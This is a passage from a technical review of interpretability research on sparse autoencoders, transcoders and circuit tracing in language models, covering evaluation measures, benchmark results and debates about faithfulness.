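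On GPT-2 small, Gradient SAEs damaged predictions slightly less than TopK SAEs at the same L0. At an L0 of 32, 34% of the latents in Gradient SAEs were dead, against 43% for TopK and 29% for end-to-end SAEs. The difference from TopK was larger in steering, where adding a latent's direction to the activations raised the probability of the tokens it points towards by, on average, more than five times as much for Gradient SAEs. Olmo and colleagues noted that end-to-end latents seem to have less influence on the output than ordinary ones, possibly because they use regions that real activations never occupy. These were small SAEs, trained on about 14 million tokens. Gradient SAEs also need a backward pass through the language model to rank latents, and the gradient depends on the actual next token, which isn't available to the model when it makes its prediction.

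Karvonen (2025), in *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training*, found that adding KL divergence to the loss only in a short final fine-tuning stage can work about as well as using it throughout training. Karvonen trained TopK SAEs on Gemma 2 2B with squared error for 475 million tokens, then added KL divergence for the last 25 million, rescaling it at every batch to equal the squared error. At k = 40, 80 and 160, this matched or beat using both terms for all 500 million tokens, in about half the time, but it did worse at k = 20. Across the experiments, fine-tuning closed 20 to 50% of the gap in loss between the SAE and the original model.

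A correction of only rank 2 to the SAE's weights captured more than half of that gain. Much of the damage that ordinary SAEs do therefore seems to come from a simple error rather than a dictionary full of irrelevant directions, which weakens Apollo's diagnosis. However, the settings differ in that Apollo's SAEs used an L1 penalty, and Karvonen's full-length runs penalised error at the SAE's own layer instead of at later ones.

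### How OpenAI judged its latents

In OpenAI's June 2024 paper on TopK SAEs, Gao and colleagues trained the SAEs on reconstruction but did not treat it as the goal. They pointed out that an infinitely large dictionary could reconstruct perfectly with one latent per token and reveal nothing. They measured quality in four other ways.

**Downstream loss.** With the 16-million-latent SAE inserted, GPT-4 had a loss recovered of 98.2%, but its predictions were only as good as those of a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's pretraining compute. Both figures describe the same increase in loss. Loss recovered measures it relative to the increase from zeroing the residual stream. If zeroing raised the loss by 10, for example, the missing 1.8% would be an increase of 0.18. Loss falls so slowly late in pretraining that a reduction of 0.18 can take most of the training run.

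A small increase in loss can correspond to a large drop in pretraining compute. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) report a final loss of 2.71 for a model with 67 million parameters. A loss of 2.84 corresponded to 27% of the model's pretraining compute, and a loss of 2.94 to 12%. They knew of no work besides OpenAI's that reported this measure for a decomposition method.

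The team probed the latents with 61 yes-or-no classification tasks, on properties such as sentiment and language. For each task, it fitted a one-variable classifier to every latent and kept the best one. TopK latents generally did better than ReLU latents, and both did much better than single coordinates of the residual stream. The test takes little compute, but it is noisy and relies on researchers knowing which concepts a model ought to have.

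**Explanations.** A good explanation of a latent should cover the cases where it fires (recall) and exclude those where it does not (precision). Gao and colleagues describe a latent that fired at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". An existing automated method, which depends mostly on recall, gave the explanation "stop" a high score. They instead used a method that needs less compute and explains latents as short token patterns with wildcards. Explanations of TopK latents had over 1.5 times the recall and at least 0.9 times the precision of explanations of ReLU latents. Token patterns can describe only simple latents, though.

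**Sparsity of effects.** If a model's computation is sparse, removing one latent should change only a few predictions. The team removed latents one at a time and recorded the change in every token's score at 16 positions. They summarised each list of changes by (L1/L2)², where L1 is the sum of the absolute values and L2 is the square root of the sum of squares. If m entries change equally and the rest don't change, this equals m, so it works as a count of affected entries. Removing a latent affected the equivalent of 10 to 14% of the entries, compared with 60% for removing a coordinate of the residual stream.

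Larger dictionaries generally did better on all four measures. Raising k improved the probes and made effects sparser, but made latents harder to explain. These gains reversed at k = 512, close to the 768 dimensions of GPT-2 small's residual stream. Many activations, especially in GPT-4, still had no single clear meaning.

### A forecast, and the tests of 2025

In the comments on Gao and colleagues' post, a reader asked when researchers would have tools that could tell whether a model is scheming. Leo Gao replied that SAEs might not efficiently capture every kind of information, such as features with a circular structure, and that SAEs on the residual stream were not quite the right tool for finding circuits. Gao guessed that working out these two problems would take "a year or two" and that scaling up to all of a model's behaviour might add another year, but described the numbers as "very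 low confidence and basically made up".

The first large tests of usefulness came within a year, and their results were discouraging. In *SAEBench*, Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) trained over 200 SAEs of seven designs, compared them mostly on Gemma 2 2B, and scored them on eight measures. One measure tests whether changing latents can make the model say that Paris is in Japan while still saying that people in Paris speak French. Another takes a classifier that has learned to use gender as a clue to profession, and tests whether switching off a few latents stops it from doing so.

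Better reconstruction did not reliably lead to better scores. At L0 below 100, BatchTopK preserved the model's predictions best and Matryoshka SAEs came fifth of seven, yet Matryoshka SAEs did best on five of the eight measures. Increasing dictionary size also helped less than OpenAI's results had suggested. Larger dictionaries reconstructed better and had more interpretable latents, but most designs became worse at isolating concepts as they grew. Matryoshka SAEs mostly avoided this decline. On several tasks, methods that do not use SAEs did better than every SAE.

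Karvonen also found that end-to-end SAEs, trained with KL divergence throughout, scored notably lower than ordinary SAEs on several of the benchmark's measures, despite their better predictions. Short fine-tuning had mixed effects, depending on the design and the task. Karvonen suggested that end-to-end latents might reflect the model's computation more faithfully but be more entangled. This is possible, but less convincing because Apollo's pure end-to-end latents changed from seed to seed.

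Google DeepMind's test was closer to a practical safety problem. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues trained classifiers, called probes, on Gemma 2 9B's activations to detect harmful intent in prompts. They expected a probe that used only a few latents to depend on the relevant concepts rather than accidental patterns in the training data, and so to work better on unfamiliar prompts. They trained on 4,046 examples and tested on 3,850 from other datasets, some disguised with jailbreaks that were not in the training data.

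An ordinary linear probe on the raw activations had an AUROC (the chance that it ranks a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one) of over 0.999, even on unfamiliar prompts. Probes on a single latent could not fit the training data. Probes on about 20 latents fit it and did well on similar prompts, but they were distinctly worse on unfamiliar ones, the opposite of what the team had predicted. Fine-tuning the SAEs on chat data closed about half the gap. The SAEs also lost some of the necessary information, since a linear probe on their reconstructions scored about 0.04 to 0.05 lower on unfamiliar prompts than one on the raw activations.

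SAEs did help the team clean its data. One of the best latents for spotting harmful prompts was a question mark detector, which worked because only the harmless dataset contained questions. Fixing such flaws helped the linear probe too, so the final comparison understates what the SAEs contributed.

After this and similar results elsewhere, the team deprioritised fundamental SAE research. It still recommended SAEs for exploring puzzling behaviour, but it no longer expected them to be a "game-changer" and thought the field had over-invested in them. It released Gemma Scope 2 that December.

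*Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, by Subhash and Josh, reached much the same result in a broader study of probing. They used 113 datasets to test what a practitioner would gain by adding SAE probes to five standard methods. For each dataset, they chose the method that did best on validation data, once with SAE probes among the candidates and once without, and compared the test scores. SAE probes gave no advantage when data was scarce, classes were unbalanced, labels were wrong or the type of text shifted. Newer SAE designs were not significantly better than older ones.

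The SAE probes beat the standard methods on 2.2% of datasets when they used latents from only the last token in a text, and on 19.6% when they could use latents from every token. That share fell to 8.7% once the standard methods could use every token as well.

### Were these fair tests?

A commenter on the probing study doubted that even a perfect SAE would have outperformed ordinary probes. The study used one layer for all tasks, and a probe limited to a few latents will fail if a concept is missing from that layer or made up of many simpler ones, while an ordinary probe can still combine hundreds of weak signals. Someone replied that the choice of layer did favour ordinary probes somewhat, but doubted that it made much difference.

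Marks, who had questioned the Gated SAE's training loss in 2024, made a similar objection to DeepMind's experiment. Marks argued that it tested whether classifiers generalise better when they depend on a few sensible concepts, which is not really a claim about SAEs, and that a fairer test would let a person read the latents and rule out the irrelevant ones. DeepMind's side replied that the decision had never rested on probing alone. Other applications had failed, flaws such as absorption had accumulated, and the successes were mostly niche. The reply added that "if SAEs are awesome, it really should not be this hard".

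Marks then agreed that people who had hoped for a complete and accurate account of a model's computation had good reason to be disappointed. Marks had only ever expected approximate tools, and thought that if interpretability is ever going to be useful, it should already be useful in a rough form. The two sides therefore disagreed less than the exchange first suggests, since both saw SAEs as a way to form hypotheses about a model and neither thought that current SAEs recover its true concepts.

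### Output matching in 2026

Newer evidence has added to the doubts about training on outputs. Bushnaq and colleagues, two of whom also wrote Apollo's 2024 paper, replaced all four MLP sublayers of their 67-million-parameter model with sparse substitutes called transcoders, which they trained on KL divergence alone. They could feed each transcoder either the original model's activations or ones that already contained errors from earlier transcoders. If each transcoder copied its sublayer faithfully, it should work about equally well with either input.

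The transcoders did not perform well both on original activations and when errors could accumulate. Those trained on original activations raised the loss by as little as 0.18 when tested the same way, but by 2.9 to 3.5 when errors could accumulate. Those trained with accumulating errors had learned to compensate for one another's errors, and raised the loss by 1.6 to 2.2 on original activations. They were also less consistent across seeds. On a scale where 1 means identical directions, the average best match between two runs was 0.44, compared with 0.81 for transcoders trained to reconstruct each sublayer's output. Bushnaq and colleagues were unsure how much this inconsistency mattered, because a network may have many equally valid decompositions. Their own method, which decomposes the model's weights instead of its activations, was far more stable across the two tests but scored only about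 0.5 across seeds.

A good average match can also hide failures on particular tasks. *Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compares three pairs of SAEs on GPT-2, each with a new design and a standard one. In every pair, the new design had 1 to 3% lower KL divergence on ordinary text, but higher error on a task that requires the model to prefer the correct name over an incorrect one.

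## Attention-output autoencoders and transcoders: from activations to circuits

An SAE can show what a model represents at one point, but little about how the model computed that representation. To study the computation, researchers in the first half of 2024 applied SAEs to attention layers and replaced MLP sublayers with transcoders, hoping to trace circuits.

### Crediting latents to attention heads

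An attention layer contains several heads that work in parallel. For each token, a head gives a weight to that token and every earlier one, then takes the weighted sum of short vectors computed from these tokens. The layer joins the heads' results end to end into one vector. A final linear map turns this vector into the output that the layer adds to the residual stream.

Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues published *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* on 25 June 2024, following Alignment Forum posts from earlier that year. They trained SAEs on the joined vector of head outputs, before the final map, rather than one SAE per head, because several heads may write a concept together. Later experiments at Anthropic support this choice. In *Progress on Attention*, Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues found that when each latent had to rely on a single head, their models usually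 needed two to four times as many active latents for the same error.

Since the final map is linear, an SAE trained after it should find the same concepts, but the heads' contributions would already be mixed. Before the map, each latent's decoder direction consists of slices, one per head. The share of a latent credited to head k is the length of its slice divided by the total length of all the slices:

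‖dₖ‖ / (‖d₁‖ + ‖d₂‖ + …)

If a layer had three heads with slices of length 0.8, 0.6 and 0, the shares would be 57%, 43% and 0%. These shares depend only on the SAE's weights. On a particular text, a latent's encoder value also splits into one term per head, and then into one term per source token, which shows where the information came from.

On GPT-2 small, the SAEs for the 12 layers had an L0 of 3 to 21 and recovered 76 to 99% of the loss. The team inspected 30 latents per layer and judged 80% interpretable on average. The SAE for the one layer they tested in Gemma 2B did worse, with an L0 of 90, 75% of the loss recovered and 66% of latents judged interpretable.

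### What the attention latents showed

Kissane and colleagues repeatedly found latents for induction, the continuation of a sequence that appeared earlier in the text. For example, one latent fires on "black" when the text already contains "blackboard", and makes the model more likely to predict "board" next. They found hundreds of similar latents for other tokens. Other latents tracked short-range context, such as being inside a question, or long-range context, such as a text being about pets.

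The team then surveyed all 144 heads of GPT-2 small by reading the ten latents most strongly attributed to each. Early layers mostly handled syntax, middle layers handled more abstract concepts, and the last layer mostly handled grammar again. Only 14 heads had ten closely related latents, so the team estimated that about 90% of heads do at least two jobs. As a check that didn't use SAEs, they switched off each head in layer 10 in turn. The same head mattered most for both copying digits and completing URLs, two of the jobs the team had inferred from its latents.

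The most detailed test used sentences like "When John and Mary went shopping, John gave some milk to", which should end with "Mary". Kevin Wang and colleagues had already traced the circuit for this task, known as indirect object identification. Some attention heads detect that "John" is repeated, and others carry this information to the end of the sentence. There, it causes a final group of heads to attend less to "John" and copy "Mary". Part of the information was a "positional signal" that Wang and colleagues could not explain.

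Kissane and colleagues removed the latents in layer 5 one at a time and found three that noticeably affected the preference for "Mary" over "John". All three fire on repeated names, depending on whether the name's earlier occurrence came before or after "and". This suggested that the signal was the name's position relative to "and".

They tested this without SAEs, by replacing the outputs of attention layers 5 and 6 at the second "John" with outputs from another prompt. They measured how much of the preference for the right name survived, with zeroed outputs counting as 0%:

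- **Same side of "and":** The other prompt had different names and extra filler text, but the repeated name stayed on the same side of "and". 93% of the preference survived.
- **No "and":** The only change was from "and" to "alongside". 43% survived.

This is good evidence for the explanation, and it is an example of researchers using SAEs to form a hypothesis that they could then test by other means. However, the evidence concerns one circuit in a small model, and the SAEs do not explain why heads attend where they do.

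### Why attention SAEs have so many dead latents

Attention outputs proved harder to decompose at scale. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs*, measured effective rank, which reflects how many directions a set of activations spreads over. Effective rank was about 60% of the available dimensions for attention outputs and about 90% for MLP outputs and the residual stream. In a middle layer of Llama 3.1 8B, 39% of dimensions were enough to recover 99% of the loss for attention outputs, compared with over 95% at the other two sites.

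Sites with a lower effective rank also had more dead latents, probably because a randomly initialised latent points partly in directions in which the activations barely vary. Wang and colleagues therefore projected the initial decoder onto the directions with the most variation and set the initial encoder to the decoder's transpose. Combined with an optimiser suited to sparse updates, this reduced dead latents from 87% to below 1% in an SAE with a million latents.

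Besides low dimensionality, a large average offset in the activations can cause dead latents, because latents that point away from the offset are dead before training begins. *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that the same SAE design had almost no dead latents on GPT-2 but 72% on the protein model AlphaFold3.

### Why transcoders replace the MLP sublayer

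An SAE latent before an MLP sublayer affects one after it through thousands of neurons, and each neuron's response depends on the rest of the input. Suppose a neuron computes ReLU(a + b − 1), where a and b are the activations of two earlier latents. Raising a from 0 to 0.5 has no effect if b is 0, but raises the neuron's output by 0.5 if b is 1. The effect of a on one text is therefore a poor guide to its effect on others, and an average over many texts doesn't show the effect on each.

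In *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda bypassed the neurons by training a wider, sparser substitute for the whole sublayer. If x is the sublayer's input, the transcoder computes

f = ReLU(Ex + e)

TC(x) = Df + b

and training minimises

‖MLP(x) − TC(x)‖² + λ‖f‖₁

This is the baseline SAE's loss, except that the target is the sublayer's output instead of the input x.

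The advantage comes from the residual stream, which is a sum of everything that earlier components have added. An early latent with activation f and decoder direction d adds the vector fd. A later latent takes the dot product of the residual stream with its own encoder direction, w. The dot product of a sum is the sum of the dot products, so the early latent's direct contribution to the later one is

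f × (d · w)

The activation f varies with the text, but d · w depends only on the trained weights and is the same for every text.

For example, let w = (2, 1), and let two early latents have decoder directions (0.6, 0.8) and (−0.8, 0.6). Their dot products with w are 2 and −1, so the first latent always excites the later one and the second always inhibits it. On a text where their activations are 3 and 4, they contribute 6 and −4. If the later latent has an offset of −1 and no other inputs, its activation is 1. If the second latent were off and the first still had an activation of 3, the later latent's activation would be 5.

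A contribution from one token to another passes through an attention head, so it also depends on the attention weight between them. To find a circuit, the team started from one latent, kept its largest contributors and repeated the process on each. They could also replace d with the model's token embeddings to see which tokens directly excite a latent. For one latent, the top tokens included "kowski", "chenko" and "zyk", which suggests it detects Eastern European surnames.

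### Tests of the first transcoders

Dunefsky and colleagues rated 50 random latents from a transcoder and 50 from an SAE, both in layer 15 of Pythia-410M, without knowing which was which. They judged 41 of the transcoder's latents and 38 of the SAE's interpretable, and another 8 of each possibly interpretable. With samples this small, the result shows only that the transcoder's latents were about as interpretable as the SAE's. Of the interpretable latents, 16 of the SAE's seemed to fire on a single token regardless of context, compared with 6 of the transcoder's, which may be a more important difference.

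They also compared the increase in loss at different levels of sparsity on GPT-2 small, Pythia-410M and Pythia-1.4B. Transcoders matched or beat SAEs trained on MLP outputs in all three, and the gap seemed to widen in larger models. However, the team had chosen the learning rate using transcoders alone, which may have put the SAEs at a disadvantage.

*Sparse Transformer* (2026) introduces a model whose MLP output is, by construction, a sparse sum of known vectors, so the directions learned by an SAE or a transcoder can be compared with the true ones. On average, the transcoder's directions were about 53% more similar to the true ones than the SAE's. The test favours sparse methods in general, since ordinary MLP sublayers may not work this way, but it supports training on the sublayer's input and output together.

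To test circuit tracing, Dunefsky and colleagues tried to infer what a latent does without reading any text that activates it. One latent in GPT-2 small had inputs from latents for semicolons, years, surnames and opening brackets. They guessed that it fires on semicolons in citations such as "(Vaswani et al. 2017; Elhage et al. 2021)", and the examples that activated it most strongly confirmed this.

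They also studied prompts like "The war lasted from 1737 to 17", where the next two digits should be greater than 37. Hanna, Liu and Variengien had found that the MLP sublayer in layer 10 of GPT-2 small was important for this task. Using the transcoder, they could explain the sublayer's role simply, with a few latents that fire on years in certain ranges and make later years more likely.

To compare this with a neuron-based explanation, the team ranked latents and neurons by how much their activations varied across all 100 such prompts and kept only the top-ranked ones of each. With fewer than 24 kept, the latents preserved more of the behaviour than the neurons. Adding the 24th latent made performance drop sharply, because it raised every year's score about equally. Even the full transcoder did not match the original model. The circuits also leave out how attention patterns form, because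 the method takes them as given.

### Skip and cross-layer transcoders

The first transcoders had to represent everything a sublayer does with sparse latents, including any part that is close to linear. *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability* (2025) describes skip transcoders, which handle this part separately:

TC(x) = Df + b + Sx

In a skip transcoder, the matrix S maps the input directly to the output. A language model scored skip transcoders' latents as more interpretable than those of SAEs, and skip transcoders also degraded predictions less. However, S is not sparse, so the latents do not explain whatever passes through it.

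Neighbouring layers often strengthen the same concept, and separate transcoders represent it again at each layer. To simplify circuits that span many layers, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic (*Circuit Tracing*, 2025) trained cross-layer transcoders on an 18-layer model and Claude 3.5 Haiku. Each latent in a cross-layer transcoder reads the residual stream at one layer but can write to the MLP output of that layer and every later one. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", ordinary transcoders produced a chain of seven Copenhagen latents, which the cross-layer transcoder merged into latents at the first layer. The average path from input to output shortened from 3.7 steps to 2.3.

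Ameisen and colleagues then replaced all the MLP sublayers of the 18-layer model at once. With 10 million latents, the cross-layer transcoder gave the same most likely next token as the original model on 50% of prompts. The team excluded easy prompts by keeping only those that the original model got right with less than 80% confidence. The substitute's errors build up from layer to layer.

For this reason, the team studied one prompt at a time and added back the transcoder's errors as fixed terms, so that the outputs match the original model's exactly. They also held attention patterns and normalisation fixed. This produces an attribution graph, whose nodes are tokens, active latents, errors and possible outputs. As in Dunefsky and colleagues' method, each link between latents is an activation times a weight. Here, though, the weight sums over every layer the earlier latent writes to and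 every path through the fixed attention heads. Pruning removes about 90% of the nodes and 20% of the explained behaviour.

A substitute model can produce the same outputs as the original through different mechanisms, so Ameisen and colleagues changed activations in both and compared the effects. One layer later, the effects pointed in similar directions (a cosine similarity of about 0.8), but the differences grew considerably over further layers. In some graphs, the errors hid the mechanism entirely. For a disguised request to write malware, almost every node on the disguised words was an error node, so the team could not trace why the model refused.

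Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) released *circuit-tracer*, an open-source version of the method for models of up to 14 billion parameters. Work on the transcoders themselves has brought smaller gains. *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) lets layers share a single budget of active latents. At 360 latents per token, the fraction of influence that reaches the output without passing through an error node was 0.04 higher than when each layer had its own budget.

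### Explaining where heads attend

Attribution graphs that hold attention patterns fixed can miss the main step in a model's computation. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The original graph showed that the answer came from the earlier "Sally", but not why the model attended to that word.

Jermyn and colleagues added attention-output SAEs to attribution graphs and found them moderately useful, but less so than expected, because the new latents were often easy to guess from the graph without them.

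Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, broke down the attention scores instead. A head's score for a pair of tokens is qᵀWk, where q and k are the residual streams at the attending and attended tokens and W is a fixed matrix. If an SAE writes q and k as sums of latents, the score becomes a sum over pairs of latents, plus terms for offsets and errors. Each pair contributes

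(activation at q) × (activation at k) × (d_qᵀ W d_k)

where d_q and d_k are the latents' decoder directions. In the "Sally" example, heads combined a general search for names with a search for names of aunts or uncles. When the team removed the aunt-or-uncle latents from what 3 to 10% of heads could read at "Sally", the model predicted generic aunts' names instead. In a multiple-choice question, similar heads attended to the option with "correct answer" latents, and moving those latents to another option changed the answer.

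The number of possible paths through heads between two transcoder latents grows exponentially with the number of layers separating them, so Kamath and colleagues used residual-stream SAEs at every layer. This limits each link to one layer of heads but gives up the transcoder's fixed weights across MLP sublayers. The method also explains each attention score separately, although the attention a token receives depends on how its score compares with those of other tokens.

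Another approach replaces the attention layer too. *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (2025) describes a substitute with thousands of sparsely active heads, each writing in a single direction. Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention* offers graphs that combine interpretable attention with transcoders for Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model.

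### Do transcoders copy the computation?

An SAE that describes activations well is useful even if the model computed them in some unexpected way. A transcoder stands in for the computation, so it should also match how the model computes its outputs. *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (Olah, 2025) shows how a transcoder can fail to do this, using a layer that computes the absolute value of each entry in its input separately. When one particular input with three active entries made up 5% of the training data, the transcoder learned a latent for that exact input. The original layer had no such mechanism, but using one latent was sparser than using three.

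As a remedy, Olah proposed also training the transcoder to match the layer's Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of each output with respect to each input. In the toy model, this removed the memorised latent.

Cross-layer transcoders can more easily skip steps in a model's computation. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, a 2026 conference paper, illustrates this with a two-layer model that computes (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d). The first layer computes the two XORs, and the second combines them. The LessWrong post on the same work reports that the transcoder reproduced every output without using any latents in the second layer. Its first-layer latents acted as a lookup table and wrote the final answer directly.

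The sparsity penalty encourages this because it depends on the length of a latent's decoder vectors joined into one vector. If a latent writes with length 1 to each of four layers, the joined vector has length 2, so the penalty is about half that for four separate latents. In GPT-2 small, the first layer of a cross-layer transcoder often had more than three times as many active latents as later layers, while ordinary transcoders showed no such imbalance. One commenter wanted to see inputs on which the toy model and its substitute gave different answers, since a wrong circuit matters most when it leads to wrong predictions. The team agreed this was worth testing but maintained that a substitute can be unfaithful even if its predictions are always right.

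The case against using neurons has weakened. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that about 200 neurons in Llama 3.1 8B accounted for nearly all of the model's preference for the right verb form in simple sentences. Circuits built from neurons were about as small as those built from SAE latents. Earlier comparisons had often estimated each unit's importance less accurately and used the coordinates of the MLP output, which require circuits about 100 times larger.

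Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) found in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* that many transcoder latents are near copies of single neurons. They examined 13 public transcoders and counted a latent as a copy if its encoder and decoder directions both closely matched those of the same neuron. In late layers of Gemma 3, copies made up 58% of latent activations in the 1-billion-parameter model and 83% in the 27-billion-parameter model.

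The copies also accounted for nearly all of the match with the original computation. In one layer of Gemma 3 4B, the transcoder's Jacobian had a similarity of about 0.3 to the real one. The copies alone scored the same, while all the other latents together scored about 0.05. Olah had warned that superposition blurs the Jacobian, so a low score alone does not prove that a transcoder is wrong. But the other latents were also less consistent between training runs. Two transcoders with a million latents each, trained from different random seeds, shared only 22,000, about half of which were copies of neurons.

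Ameisen and colleagues had found that neurons were a worse substitute than transcoders. Shabalin and Piotrowski got the same result when they kept only the most active neurons. But after they trained a linear correction to the output, the neurons preserved the model's predictions better than transcoders. Their reconstruction was still worse, which suggests that some of what transcoders reconstruct has little effect on the model's behaviour.

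Transcoders still do better than neurons on narrow concepts. For 76% of 1,500 common two-token phrases, the best transcoder latent fired most strongly on the right phrase, while neurons almost never did. Barez and colleagues still describe transcoders as essential for analysing MLP sublayers. Shabalin and Piotrowski are less sure that the model represents the extra concepts transcoders find, and their evidence on cross-layer transcoders is preliminary.
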